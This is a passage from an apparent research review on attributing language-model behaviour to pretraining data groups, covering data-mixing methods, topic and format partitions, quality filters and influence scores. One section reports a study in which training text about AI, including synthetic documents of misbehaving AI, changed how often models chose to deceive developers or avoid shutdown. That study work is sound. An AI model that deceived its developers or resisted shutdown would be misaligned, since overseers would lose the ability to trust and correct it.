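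The regression on the Dirichlet runs predicted the ranking of new mixtures poorly, yet it led to a much better model than natural proportions did. A rough estimate of which groups are useful can be enough to improve a mixture, so this improvement doesn't show that the individual coefficients accurately attribute performance to groups.

The comparison may also be unfair to Olmix. Baniecki and colleagues applied the caps to all proxy mixtures, which forced the Dirichlet samples so close together. In their own tests with 24 topics, Chen and colleagues got a lower average loss when they limited repetition only in the final mixture (0.765 bits-per-byte) than when they limited it in the proxies too (0.786). An uncapped swarm might therefore have done better with 288 groups.

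### Tight and well-separated groups

The number of groups can also matter when developers don't estimate any coefficients. Ge, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *R&B* (Regroup and Balance). They start from the idea that documents in a group should have similar effects on training. They measure a document's effect by its alignment, which is the inner product of the gradient of the document's loss and the gradient of the loss on the evaluation data. Alignment approximates how much a small training step on the document would reduce the evaluation loss.

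A good partition should leave little to gain from moving documents between groups. Suppose two groups have the same number of documents, and the first has the higher average alignment. Let r₁ and r₂ be the largest distance of any document's alignment from its group's average, and let Δ be the difference between the two averages. Ge and colleagues prove that exchanging documents can raise the first group's average by at most

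max(0, (r₁ + r₂ − Δ) / 2)

If two groups have averages of 5 and 2 and no document is more than 1 away from its group's average, the bound is zero, because every document in the first group is better than every document in the second. If documents can be up to 3 away, the bound rises to 1.5, because the groups may overlap. The best groups are therefore tight and well separated in their gradients.

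Making groups smaller usually makes them tighter but also brings their averages closer together. Very small groups give noisy estimates, and the gradients change as the model learns. Ge and colleagues cluster embeddings rather than the gradients themselves, and assume that the embeddings reflect the gradients well enough.

### A U-shaped loss

Ge and colleagues tested how the number of groups affects training by dividing four datasets into different numbers of k-means clusters. They trained small models on equal amounts of text from each cluster, with three seeds. On three of the four datasets, the loss fell and then rose as the number of clusters increased. The table compares the best number of clusters with the datasets' original categories.

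| Dataset | Examples | Original categories | Best number of clusters | Loss with original categories | Loss with best clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly-15k | 15,000 | 8 | 7 | 2.788 | 2.761 |
| S1-59K | 59,000 | 54 | 10 | 0.7517 | 0.7449 |
| Super-NatInst | 285,000 | 38 | 30 | 2.591 | 2.454 |
| Super-NatInst Test | 3.56 million | 60 | 100 | 2.877 | 2.871 |

The best number of clusters rises with dataset size, although four datasets are too few to establish a rule. Silhouette scores correlated moderately to strongly with model performance on three of the four datasets. Ge and colleagues suggest that developers could use the score to choose the number of clusters without training any models. This would work only where distances between embeddings reflect training effects.

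Changing the number of clusters in this experiment also changed the mixture. Suppose questions about music form one of seven clusters and so make up a seventh of the training data. If a finer clustering splits them into three of nine clusters, their share rises to a third. The U-shape may therefore have arisen because some numbers of clusters happened to produce better proportions. The loss might have looked different if the researchers had found the best mixture for each number of clusters.

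Clustering also changed what the examples in each group had in common. Dolly's original categories are tasks, such as summarization and brainstorming, while the seven clusters mostly follow subjects, such as music and sports. The improvement over the original categories therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the number of groups.

Three of the datasets contain instructions with answers, and the fourth contains worked solutions to difficult problems, mostly in mathematics. The models had 125 million or 500 million parameters. These conditions differ greatly from pretraining on web text, where a single group may contain billions of tokens. The results support the idea that the number of clusters can matter, but they are weak evidence of how many a pretraining corpus needs.

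### Thousands or millions of clusters

Grangier and colleagues tested a far wider range of cluster counts with CRISP, which matches web text to sample questions from a target test. They divided the text into 64 clusters, then repeatedly divided each cluster into 64 more. The four levels had 64, 4,096, about 262,000 and about 16.7 million clusters, and the average cluster shrank from 540 billion tokens at the first level to 2 million at the last.

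In most experiments, 262,000 clusters worked best. With only 64, each cluster is so broad that its web text may have little in common with the test questions in it. With 16.7 million, the sample contains too few questions to show reliably how common each cluster is, so CRISP favours clusters that appear in the sample by chance. On MMLU, 16.7 million was the only setting in which the model predicted the sample questions better than new questions from the same test.

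The largest number of clusters also led to more repetition, because CRISP concentrated on a small part of the corpus. The model saw each training example 1.95 times on average, and it saw one example 330 times. Grangier and colleagues consider the average too low to explain the poor results. They suspect the cause was a lack of variety, since the model improved mainly on text very similar to the sample questions.

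Groups that work well in a large corpus may also be too small in a smaller one. When Grangier and colleagues reduced the web text from more than 30 trillion tokens to 120 billion, about the amount needed for one training run, CRISP repeated examples 22 times on average and lost its advantage later in training.

CRISP can use 262,000 clusters because it only counts the sample questions in each cluster and doesn't estimate the cluster's effect. Under the 3(m + 1) rule, estimating every cluster's effect would take about 786,000 runs. The number of clusters that works best for CRISP therefore applies to selecting text that resembles a test. A cluster that contains many science questions gets a high weight even if the model has already learned everything useful in it.

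### CLIMB's smaller differences

Diao and colleagues tested a narrower range of cluster counts and found much less variation in accuracy. They varied the number of clusters that CLIMB starts with and the number left after pruning and merging, then compared the average accuracy of one-billion-parameter models on six tests.

| Initial clusters | Final groups | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 21 | 59.90% |
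| 64 | 21 | 60.12% |
| 100 | 21 | 60.44% |
| 1,000 | 21 | 60.41% |
| 2,000 | 21 | 60.24% |
| 1,000 | 15 | 60.59% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 60.25% |

Accuracy varied by 0.7 points across the numbers of clusters tested. Random selection scored 57.93%. Doubling the number of proxy runs with the standard 21 groups raised accuracy to 61.12%, a larger gain than any change in the number of clusters produced. Diao and colleagues conclude that CLIMB is not particularly sensitive to the number of clusters.

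With a fixed number of runs, some decline would be expected when the final number of groups rises from 15 to 30, but the decline here is small enough to be chance. The table does not show whether hundreds of groups would help, since the final number only doubles. Changing the initial number also affects which text the quality filter removes, because the filter keeps or discards whole clusters.

Similar accuracy with different numbers of groups doesn't imply that the same text receives the credit, just as with a change of embedding model. A group that looks valuable when CLIMB forms 15 groups may turn out to contain a useful part and a useless part when it forms 30.

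### Is there a best number?

The best number of groups differed across experiments. CRISP did best with 262,000 clusters, while CLIMB worked about equally well with 15 to 30 groups. *R&B* did best with between 7 and 100 clusters, depending on the dataset. DoGraph, which groups text by its effect on the model, did best with 11. These methods use their groups for different purposes, and their corpora range from thousands of examples to trillions of tokens.

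Theory doesn't determine how many groups to use either. Baniecki and colleagues note that their formula describes how error grows with the number of groups, but not how much useful variation a finer partition will reveal. That depends on the text. For example, splitting science into tutorials and forum threads is worthwhile only if the two have different effects, since otherwise it just makes the estimates less certain.

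The number of groups should also depend on the research question. A developer who only needs a better data mixture can tolerate errors in individual coefficients and may benefit from hundreds of groups. Someone who wants to know whether health text improves a model needs a precise estimate for one large group.

A researcher could use fine groups for both purposes by averaging their coefficients within each topic. With 288 equal groups and 24 topics, each average would combine 12 coefficients. If their errors are roughly independent, the average has a standard error about 3.5 times smaller than a single coefficient's. But under the formula for capped groups, a swarm of the same size run directly on the 24 topics would still be about 3.6 times more precise than these averages, because adding or removing whole topics creates a much stronger contrast between runs. It is therefore more efficient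 to measure topics first and split only those where a difference between formats would affect a decision.

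## Do different groupings point to different causes?

Researchers can attribute a result only to the groups they define, so they may attribute it to science if they divide the corpus by topic and to tutorials if they divide it by format. Wettig and colleagues compared groupings by dividing their 200-billion-token web corpus into 24 topics, 24 formats and 24 k-means clusters. Because all three had 24 groups, the number of groups cannot explain any difference in the results.

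For each partition, Wettig and colleagues trained 512 proxy models with 50 million parameters on one billion tokens each. They used a version of RegMix to find the mixture with the lowest predicted loss on two tests, HellaSwag and MMLU, and capped each group at 6.5 times its natural share. They then trained one-billion-parameter models on 29 billion tokens from the chosen mixtures and scored them on nine tests. They also combined the topic and format mixtures by multiplying the shares, so science tutorials, for example, received the science share times the tutorial share.

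| Mixture (accuracy in %) | HellaSwag | MMLU | ARC Easy | ARC Challenge | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural proportions | 57.5 | 30.3 | 62.2 | 34.0 | 51.6 |
| Clusters | 59.4 | 31.8 | 66.1 | 35.2 | 53.2 |
| Topics | 56.2 | 31.4 | 70.3 | 40.6 | 53.7 |
| Formats | 60.9 | 31.7 | 65.8 | 35.9 | 53.4 |
| Topics and formats combined | 60.1 | 32.7 | 69.7 | 38.8 | 54.6 |

The three basic partitions have average scores within half a point of each other, but they differ much more on individual tests. Grouping by topic raises the ARC Easy score by 8.1 points, about twice as much as grouping by cluster or format. On HellaSwag, grouping by format raises the score by 3.4 points, while grouping by topic lowers it by 1.3.

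The accuracy of the regressions doesn't help to choose between these accounts, because all three groupings predict loss well. When Wettig and colleagues held back 50 proxy runs and predicted their average loss on the two tests, the rank correlation between predicted and actual loss was 0.91 for topics, formats and clusters.

### The groups behind each mixture

The researchers also searched for a separate mixture for each test. The table shows the groups whose shares grew most, with their natural and new shares.

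| | Mixture for MMLU | Mixture for HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | Science & Technology (4.1% to 26.3%), Health (6.5% to 14.0%), History (tripled to 6.7%) | Home & Hobbies (5.9% to 16.5%), Sports & Fitness (7.3% to 12.3%), Fashion & Beauty (2.4% to 4.8%) |
| Formats | Academic Writing (2.7% to 16.8%), Knowledge Article (3.6% to 6.8%), Q&A Forum (0.8% to 2.4%) | Tutorial (3.6% to 20.2%), Personal Blog (22.9% to 31.5%) |

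These preferences are plausible because MMLU contains exam questions, while HellaSwag contains questions about how descriptions of everyday activities continue. The preferences also explain why the topic mixture did badly on HellaSwag in the main comparison. The topic mixture for both tests kept Science & Technology at 25.5% but cut Home & Hobbies to 10.9% and Sports & Fitness to 4.5%, below its natural share. The format mixture included both 20.3% tutorials and 16.9% academic writing, about as much of each as the separate mixtures had.

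With HellaSwag as the only target, topics do nearly as well as formats:

| Target of the mixture | Groups | HellaSwag | MMLU | ARC Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Clusters | 61.0 | 30.5 | 64.4 |
| HellaSwag | Topics | 60.1 | 30.1 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag | Formats | 60.6 | 31.1 | 64.3 |
| HellaSwag | Topics and formats combined | 61.4 | 30.2 | 64.4 |
| MMLU | Clusters | 57.0 | 32.0 | 64.2 |
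| MMLU | Topics | 52.7 | 32.3 | 70.2 |
| MMLU | Formats | 56.3 | 32.0 | 66.2 |
| MMLU | Topics and formats combined | 54.1 | 33.2 | 71.4 |

A researcher who ran only the topic experiment might conclude that text about homes and hobbies improves HellaSwag scores. With only the format experiment, they might credit tutorials, and with only the cluster experiment, a set of unnamed clusters. The three models score within a point of each other. Even if the researchers used all 10,042 validation questions, each score would have a standard error of about half a point, before counting random variation in training. These results therefore give no reason to prefer one explanation. The explanations may also involve many of the same pages, since a guide to repairing a tap is both Home & Hobbies and a tutorial.

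ARC Easy gives clearer evidence for an effect of topic. The two topic mixtures with about a quarter of their text from Science & Technology score 70.2% and 70.3%, while the one with only 2.3% scores 63.3%. No cluster or format mixture scores above 66.2%. But the first two topic mixtures also differ from the third in many other topics, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of science text.

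### Do topics and formats earn the same credit twice?

The combined mixtures offer a rough test of whether topics and formats contribute separately. In the mixtures for HellaSwag, topics alone gain 2.6 points and formats alone gain 3.1. If these effects were separate and additive, the combination would gain 5.7 points, but it gains 3.9. In the mixtures for both tests, average accuracy rises by 2.1 points with topics alone, 1.8 with formats alone and 3.0 with the combination, which is less than the 3.9 expected if the effects were additive.

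One explanation is that the gains attributed to the two partitions come partly from the same pages. Diminishing returns or a shortage of text would also reduce the combined gain. When a topic–format pair had too few documents to fill its share, the researchers used all of them and increased the shares of the other pairs to compensate.

The pattern also depends on the test. In the mixtures for both tests, combining topics and formats gains 2.4 points on MMLU, almost exactly the sum of the separate gains. On ARC Easy, adding the format mixture to the topic mixture gives no further gain. In a second evaluation on 22 tasks, which measures accuracy relative to chance, topics alone score 28.5, slightly above the combination's 28.2.

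### Seven sources or twelve topics

In *Unsupervised Topic Models are Data Mixers for Pre-training Language Models*, an earlier version of *Topic Over Source*, Peng, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) compared topics with provenance labels using SlimPajama, a corpus of 627 billion tokens with seven named sources: arXiv, books, C4, Common Crawl, GitHub, Stack Exchange and Wikipedia. They applied the same two mixing methods to these sources and to their 12 DataWeave topics, then trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens.

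The two methods were RegMix and temperature sampling, which shrinks large groups and enlarges small ones by a fixed formula. The researchers also changed some topic shares by hand.

| Mixture | Average accuracy on nine tests (%) | Gain over natural proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural proportions | 43.49 | – |
| RegMix with 7 sources | 43.89 | 0.40 |
| RegMix with 12 topics | 44.39 | 0.90 |
| Temperature sampling with 7 sources | 43.81 | 0.31 |
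| Temperature sampling with 12 topics | 44.67 | 1.18 |
| Less Entertainment | 44.58 | 1.09 |
| More Science | 45.06 | 1.57 |
| More Science, Relationships and Health | 45.23 | 1.74 |

Grouping data by topic scored 0.5 points higher than grouping it by source with RegMix, and 0.9 points higher with temperature sampling. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the variety of text within a source. For example, C4 contains both science and entertainment, so changing its share changes both together.

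This explanation is reasonable, but the comparison also changes the number of groups from seven to twelve. A useful control would split the seven sources at random into twelve groups, to match the number of topics without adding information about content.

The results for temperature sampling are a stronger reason for caution. The method doesn't use model performance, so it doesn't estimate which topics help, yet it produced a better topic mixture than RegMix. It cut Entertainment from 23.9% to 12.1% and raised Relationships from 1.1% to 6.9% only because Entertainment was large and Relationships was small. A partition can therefore lead to a good mixture without any attribution.

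RegMix also changed the shares of some topics in the opposite direction from the manual changes that worked best. It raised Entertainment to 29.1% and set Science at 5.5%, slightly below its natural share. The model did slightly better than with RegMix when Peng and colleagues instead reduced Entertainment to 11.6%, and better still when they raised Science to 27.5%.

Part of the disagreement may come from the proxy models, which had only one million parameters. Chen and colleagues found that proxies of this size match large models less closely. The choice of outcome to measure could also contribute. As Wettig and colleagues note, the original RegMix uses loss on C4 as a substitute for task performance, and text that helps a model predict web pages may do little to help it answer science questions.

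### Why Science, Relationships and Health?

Peng and colleagues chose these three topics after a separate experiment. They trained a model on 30 billion tokens in natural proportions, then continued for another 30 billion with a larger share of one topic. Increasing Science raised average accuracy by 1.42 points, Relationships by 0.88 and Health by 0.79. Increasing Entertainment lowered it by 0.16.

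These experiments intervene directly on named groups, so they are better evidence for attribution than the weights in an optimized mixture. Which topic helps most also depends on what the tests cover, so the finding that Science helps most partly reflects which tests were averaged. Additional science text raised the ARC Easy score from 57.0% to 64.2%, and Science was the most common topic in ARC and in SciQ, another test of science questions, according to the researchers' topic classifier. But the science text lowered average accuracy on the four commonsense tests from 46.9% to 46.5%, while Relationships text raised it to 48.1%.

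The smaller effects may be unreliable. Increasing one topic takes text away from the others, so if effects are linear and every topic grew by the rule that Peng and colleagues describe for Science, the twelve effects should average zero when weighted by the topics' natural shares. They average about +0.26, so either the effects are not linear or the comparison model happened to score about a quarter of a point too low. A quarter of a point is small compared with the gain from Science, but larger than the reported effects of Technology, Politics, Law, Finance, Community and Entertainment.

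Many topic boundaries are also uncertain, since GPT-4o's first choice of topic often differed from the pipeline's. Text labeled "Relationships" may include personal advice, fiction and discussions of family life. The experiment supports adding more text with this label, but it doesn't establish that the subject itself improves commonsense reasoning.

### Two estimates for the same topics

Two methods can credit different groups even when the partition is the same. Baniecki and colleagues applied LinMix to WebOrganizer's 24 topics with HellaSwag as the target, as Wettig and colleagues had done with RegMix. The table compares Wettig and colleagues' mixture with LinMix's coefficients, which are positive for topics worth more than average. A topic at its cap has about six times its natural share.

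| Topic | Natural share | Share in the RegMix mixture | LinMix result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home & Hobbies | 5.9% | 16.5% | Positive, filled to its cap |
| Adult | 1.1% | 2.7% | Positive, filled to its cap |
| Fashion & Beauty | 2.4% | 4.8% | Positive |
| Social Life | 4.8% | 6.1% | Positive |
| Sports & Fitness | 7.3% | 12.3% | Not positive |
| Software | 2.7% | 3.2% | Not positive |
| Health | 6.5% | 5.1% | Positive, filled to its cap |
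| Food & Dining | 3.6% | 3.1% | Positive, filled to its cap |
| Industrial | 1.7% | 1.4% | Positive |
| Games | 3.0% | 1.8% | Positive |

RegMix clearly increases six topics, and LinMix gives positive coefficients to eight. Four topics are on both lists, namely Home & Hobbies, Adult, Fashion & Beauty and Social Life. Two unrelated lists of these lengths would share two topics on average, so this is only modest agreement. The methods disagree on Health, which RegMix reduces to 5.1% of the training text, while LinMix's linear rule would give it roughly 39%.

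The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the regression method, because the studies also used different proxy models and proxy mixtures, and Wettig and colleagues penalized mixtures that moved far from natural proportions. A mixture weight also differs from a coefficient because it depends on which other groups are in the mixture. Still, the two studies point to opposite conclusions about whether health text helps with HellaSwag.

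The results from Baniecki and colleagues' target models do not establish which topics deserve the credit. With diminishing returns assumed, LinMix beat RegMix by only half a percentage point in HellaSwag accuracy. RegMix had slightly lower loss on the correct answers, at 0.781 bits per byte, compared with 0.785 for LinMix and 0.788 for natural proportions.

Filling the four highest-ranked topics to their caps gave a loss of 0.795, which was worse than the loss with natural proportions. This mixture should have been the best if the coefficients were fixed effects that carried over to the larger model. Baniecki and colleagues attribute the failure to too narrow a selection of topics for a run of 32 billion tokens.

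The experiment with 40 groups shows that one estimate can be clearly better than another. RegMix gave similar mixtures for HellaSwag, programming and mathematics, while LinMix's differed by task. LinMix reduced the share of code and mathematics for HellaSwag, increased the share of programming languages for programming, and increased the share of mathematics and science for mathematics.

The target models' results support LinMix's distinctions. On MBPP, a test of short Python programs, the model trained on LinMix's mixture solved 44.4% of the problems, compared with 30.4% for both the model trained on RegMix's mixture and the one trained on natural proportions. RegMix missed an effect that could have been detected with its groups. Two partitions can therefore appear to point to different causes because the experiment on one of them failed to find an effect.

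### How much can groups copy from a quality filter?

Wettig and colleagues used two quality filters, which score pages individually, to measure what groups leave out. FineWeb-Edu's filter rates educational value, and DCLM-fasttext rates similarity to a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

A filter also changes the mixture of topics and formats. FineWeb-Edu's filter, for example, raises Science & Technology from 4.1% to 15.8% and Knowledge Articles from 3.6% to 15.2%, and cuts Entertainment from 8.1% to 1.6%. The researchers recorded the topic and format shares in each filtered dataset, then drew random documents from the unfiltered corpus in the same proportions. This reproduces a filter's effect on the mixture without its selection of pages within each group.

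| Average accuracy on nine tests (%) | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|
| Natural proportions | 51.6 | 51.6 |
| Topic shares copied | 52.4 | 51.8 |
| Format shares copied | 52.5 | 52.0 |
| Topic and format shares copied | 53.8 | 52.8 |
| The filter itself | 54.2 | 55.1 |
| Share of the filter's gain recovered by copying both | 84% | 35% |

Topics and formats together therefore seem to recover most of the gain from FineWeb-Edu's filter, while the gain from DCLM-fasttext depends more on choosing the right documents within each topic and format. For FineWeb-Edu, topics alone recover 29% of the gain and formats alone recover 33%, so a researcher with only one partition would attribute most of the gain to something else.

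The 84% figure is imprecise because it is the ratio of two small differences, 2.2 and 2.6 points. If the copied mixture had scored half a point lower, the figure would be 65%. It also applies only to average accuracy; on MMLU, the copied mixture recovers 73% of the gain.

The results were very different for perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. On held-out text from the unfiltered corpus, perplexity was 12.1 after training on the natural proportions, 12.9 after training on a mixture that copied FineWeb-Edu's shares, and 14.7 after training on the filtered data itself. The copied mixture thus reproduced only 31% of the increase caused by the filter. Two datasets can therefore have similar effects on a set of benchmarks but very different effects on what a model learns about ordinary web text.

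In another comparison, Wettig and colleagues used their combined topic–format mixture for all three models, but chose the pages within each group at random, with the FineWeb-Edu filter, or with the DCLM-fasttext filter. Random selection gave 54.6%, FineWeb-Edu 56.2%, and DCLM-fasttext 56.1%. Topic and format shares cannot account for these gains of about 1.5 points, since the models had nearly the same amount of each topic and format.

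The researchers suggest spelling mistakes and factual errors as examples of properties their groups don't capture. The experiment doesn't identify which properties matter, and an educational filter may also separate narrower subjects within a topic. Science & Technology includes both school physics lessons and specialist engineering reports, so subject matter could still explain some of the remaining effect.

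### Removing and adding text about AI

Benchmark scores measure abilities, but researchers also want to know where a model's behaviour comes from. To find out, they can start with a hypothesis and define a group of training data to test it. For example, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether text about AI systems affects how a model expects an AI assistant to behave.

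The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of longer and higher-quality text. For one model, they used keyword lists to remove text about AI and negative portrayals of other intelligent non-human entities. They replaced the flagged text, 9.3% of the web text, with repeats of other documents to keep the total number of tokens the same. For two other models, they kept the original text and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the tokens, that described AI systems behaving either well or badly.

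The test presented situations in which an AI could, for example, deceive its developers or avoid shutdown. The model chose between an aligned action, which respected its developers' intentions, and a misaligned one. Some questions came from articles and had matching synthetic documents, while others came from textbooks and had none.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
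|---|---|---|
| Original | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing AI text had a large effect on both sets of questions. So did adding positive examples, even on questions for which the researchers had generated no documents. The evidence for an effect from adding negative examples is weaker, because the effect did not extend to the textbook questions.

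Grouping the data by source would not have revealed this, because all of the main training text came from DCLM, whose only source is Common Crawl. Even in a corpus with several sources, an experiment could detect the effect only if the proportion of AI text differed between them. If AI text made up 12% of source A and 6% of source B, moving ten percentage points of the budget from B to A would add only 0.6 percentage points of AI text. If the 14-point effect on article questions is proportional to the amount of AI text, misaligned choices would rise by about 0.9 points, which would be easy to miss.

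WebOrganizer's topics would also split the relevant text. A technical article about AI belongs to Science & Technology, while a review of a film about a murderous computer belongs to Entertainment. Each topic would contain mostly unrelated text, so its coefficient would be a poor measure of the effect of AI stories. The researchers used keyword lists to gather this text into one group because they already suspected that it mattered.

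Text about AI doesn't always have the same effect either. The ordinary AI text raised the rate of misaligned choices, while the added documents about well-behaved systems lowered it sharply. A group that combined the two could have a positive, negative or zero coefficient, depending on its contents. The important difference here is how the text portrays AI, which neither a source label nor a broad topic records.

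Training order also matters. Tice and colleagues compared adding positive examples throughout training with adding about a tenth as many in the final 1%. After further training to follow instructions and behave safely, the models made misaligned choices at similar rates, 13.2% and 15.2% respectively. A mixture share is the same whether its tokens come early or late, so we would not predict from it that so much less text could work almost as well.

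The same later training also reversed one comparison. Immediately after pretraining, the model that had seen additional examples of bad behaviour made misaligned choices more often than the one trained on the original text, but after the later training it made them less often.

Tice and colleagues trained each model only once because every run took about 20,000 GPU-hours. They averaged results over eight versions of each prompt, which reduces variation from the test but not from training. Random guessing would produce 50% misaligned choices, so the original model's 45% is weak evidence of a settled preference. The drops to 9% and 6% are much harder to explain by chance, though they may show only a change in how the models answer this kind of question.

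### Toxic text can be smaller than a document

Longpre and colleagues detected an effect on toxic language by removing source groups from the Pile, but even a whole document may be too large a unit for attributing it. Matlin and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Coalson and colleagues, who trained a 160-million-parameter model on one billion tokens of OpenWebText and estimated which documents contributed to toxic output. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest estimated contributions reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of all documents reduced it by 33% but made perplexity 21% worse.

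The document scores combined several influences, including common function words and isolated unusual words in harmless text. Coalson and colleagues then subtracted what the toxic examples had in common with non-toxic ones, and penalized small clusters of high-scoring tokens during training. This affected about 2% of the tokens and reduced toxicity by a factor of four to ten in models of up to one billion parameters, while their output remained fluent.

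OpenWebText is a single source, so source labels could not have located these passages. Partitioning by topic or format would also have grouped the harmful tokens with the harmless text around them. Here, attributing to short passages instead of documents made a practical difference.

Removing toxic text does not always produce the safest model. Tice and colleagues cite Li and colleagues (2025) and Maini and colleagues (2025), who found that exposure to toxic text during pretraining helped models represent undesirable output and ultimately become safer. As with text about misaligned AI, the apparent effect of toxic text can depend on later training.

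### From a better mixture to a cause

A partition can produce a better mixture without explaining more of the differences between documents. Suppose 10% of a corpus is excellent text with an effect of 6, 80% is ordinary text with an effect of 2, and 10% is spam with an effect of −6. Effects add up, and the training run uses one tenth of the corpus without repetition.

| Partition | Variance in document effects captured | Best possible outcome |
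|---|---|---|
| Spam and everything else | 82% | 2.4 |
| Excellent text and everything else | 27% | 6 |

Separating the spam explains three times as much variance but leads to a much worse mixture. The developer needs only one tenth of the text, so identifying the best tenth is more useful than identifying the worst. Average accuracy in a mixing experiment depends on how well a partition finds text worth selecting, which is only part of explaining why documents differ.

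The limits on each group's share also affect which groups look important. In the MMLU mixture, Science & Technology has 6.4 times its natural share and Academic Writing 6.2 times, both close to the maximum of 6.5, so their weights might have been higher without the limit. Q&A Forums make up only 0.8% of the corpus, so they could not exceed about 5% of the mixture no matter how useful each page was. A large weight can therefore reflect a large supply of text as well as a large effect.

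Chance is another problem, especially since the studies report only one target model for most mixtures. Wettig and colleagues caution that their predicted mixtures are sensitive to noise and may not transfer to other model sizes. They also say their taxonomy is not a definitive ground truth.

A control with random groups would help measure the noise. Researchers could shuffle the 24 topic labels among the documents, keep group sizes the same, and repeat the whole procedure. The shuffled groups would have almost identical contents, so any apparent differences in their value would come from the proxy runs, the regression or the search. None of these mixing studies reports such a control. For WebOrganizer, the additional swarm would take about 360 GPU-hours and each target model another 183.

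A controlled comparison can show that a data mixture helps without confirming the reason for choosing it. Matlin and colleagues make this distinction for attribution in general. They treat a readable group name as a hypothesis about what caused a result, because the group's writing style, source or vocabulary could also have produced it.

Researchers could test the competing explanations for HellaSwag by changing one property at a time. One mixture would contain more tutorials but keep every topic at its natural share, and another would contain more Home & Hobbies text but keep every format at its natural share. If only the first improved HellaSwag, that would favour tutorials over household subjects as the explanation. The labels Wettig and colleagues published are enough to build both mixtures. Training three models on each mixture and three on natural proportions would take about 1,650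 GPU-hours at the scale they used.

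## What do influence scores show when totalled by group?

Researchers can compute influence scores without retraining a model, so they can study a large model that already exists. They score each document's effect on one of the model's outputs, then combine the scores by source, topic or format.

### From gradients to a score

To apply the influence formula from the first section, researchers estimate the curvature matrix H from a sample of training text and multiply the gradient of the loss on an answer by the inverse of H. This gives less weight to directions in which the training loss curves steeply, because a single document can shift the parameters only slightly there. They then take the dot product of the result with each document's gradient.

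For example, suppose a model has two parameters, the answer's gradient is (2, 4), and H has 1 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying the answer's gradient by the inverse of H gives (2, 1). A document with gradient (3, 1) then scores 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7, and one with gradient (−1, 1) scores −1. A positive score means training on the document lowers the loss on the answer, so the first document helps and the second slightly hurts.

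### Three ways to credit a group

Researchers can add up the scores in a group, average them, or compare the group's share of the top-ranked documents with its share of the corpus. These can give three different winners. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents:

| Group | Documents | Scores | Sum | Mean | Share of top 25 ÷ share of corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 900 | 0.1 each | 90 | 0.1 | 0 |
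| Textbooks | 50 | 1 each | 50 | 1 | 0 |
| Forum threads | 50 | Half 5, half −5 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Web pages have the largest sum because there are so many of them. The sum estimates the effect of removing the whole group. Textbooks have the highest mean. The mean is the better guide for moving a fixed training budget between groups, because it corresponds to the regression coefficient that Baniecki and colleagues derive. Forum threads have the highest ratio in the last column, but that ranking depends on the cutoff. Among the top 75 documents, the ratio is 13.3 for textbooks and 6.7 for forum threads.

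A researcher who looked only at the top places would miss that the forum threads also fill the bottom 25. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) measure variation within a group as half the variance of its scores, which is 12.5 for the forum threads and zero for the other two groups. In experiments with small models, mostly image classifiers, the usual sum tended to be less accurate for groups with more variation. Splitting a group into clusters does not change its total, but it can reveal that positive and negative scores cancel out. Here the two halves of the forum threads would total 125 and −125.

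Researchers who need only a group's total can add up the documents' gradients first and multiply once, which gives the same result as adding up individual scores. *TiKMiX* (2025) uses gradient accumulation to score a whole data domain. This saves computation, but without individual scores, researchers cannot tell whether helpful and harmful documents cancel out.

### Which sources matter for reasoning and for facts?

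The most detailed results by source come from Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Scoring the whole corpus for one question would take about as much computation as pretraining, so they scored a sample of 5 million documents of 512 tokens each.

Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line or simple equations. The scores covered the whole answer, including the intermediate steps. To reduce noise when comparing sources, the researchers divided each score by the size of the document's gradient. The table shows how many times more often a source appeared among the top 50 documents than in the training data.

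| Questions | Source | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Math & Trivia | 27 | 16 |
| Facts | Wikipedia | 5 | 6 |
| Reasoning | StackExchange | 50 | 62 |
| Reasoning | Math & Trivia | 24 | 21 |

StackExchange's share of the top documents can't exceed 100%, so a ratio of 62 means it makes up at most 1.6% of the training data. The ratios approach 1 further down the ranking. For reasoning questions, other code sources appeared about twice as often as expected.

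The bottom of the ranking looked almost the same, with StackExchange and code also over-represented among the documents that most reduced the probability of the models' answers. Like the forum threads in the example, both sources may contain very helpful and very harmful documents, so these ratios do not establish that adding more StackExchange text would improve reasoning.

Group totals are probably more meaningful for reasoning than for facts. In the 7B model, document scores for different reasoning questions about slopes had an average correlation of 0.32, compared with 0.06 for different factual questions. The answer appeared in the top 500 documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7% of the reasoning questions. Wikipedia's total score for factual knowledge may therefore combine the effects of many pages, each of which helps with only a few questions.

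The source patterns were also more stable than the individual scores. On questions that both models answered, the two models' document scores had an average correlation of only 0.02, but the same sources were over-represented for both. Lee and colleagues found something similar when they changed the random seed or optimizer, although their groups were synthetic.

### Is it the website, the format or the subject?

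StackExchange is a network of question-and-answer sites, many of them about programming or mathematics. Its high ratio could come from the code, the subject matter, the question-and-answer format or the step-by-step solutions.

Ruis and colleagues checked whether the influential documents contained code by classifying the 500 that appeared most often among the 7B model's top 5,000 for reasoning questions. Most were code, compared with a small fraction of randomly chosen documents. But code alone does not explain the StackExchange result, because other code sources had a ratio of only about 2.

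Some of the effect seems to come from the wording or layout of the questions. As a control, the researchers used questions that resembled the reasoning questions but required no calculation, such as one asking for a slope that the prompt had already stated. StackExchange and code were over-represented for these too. Document scores were most similar when two answers used the same procedure and formatting.

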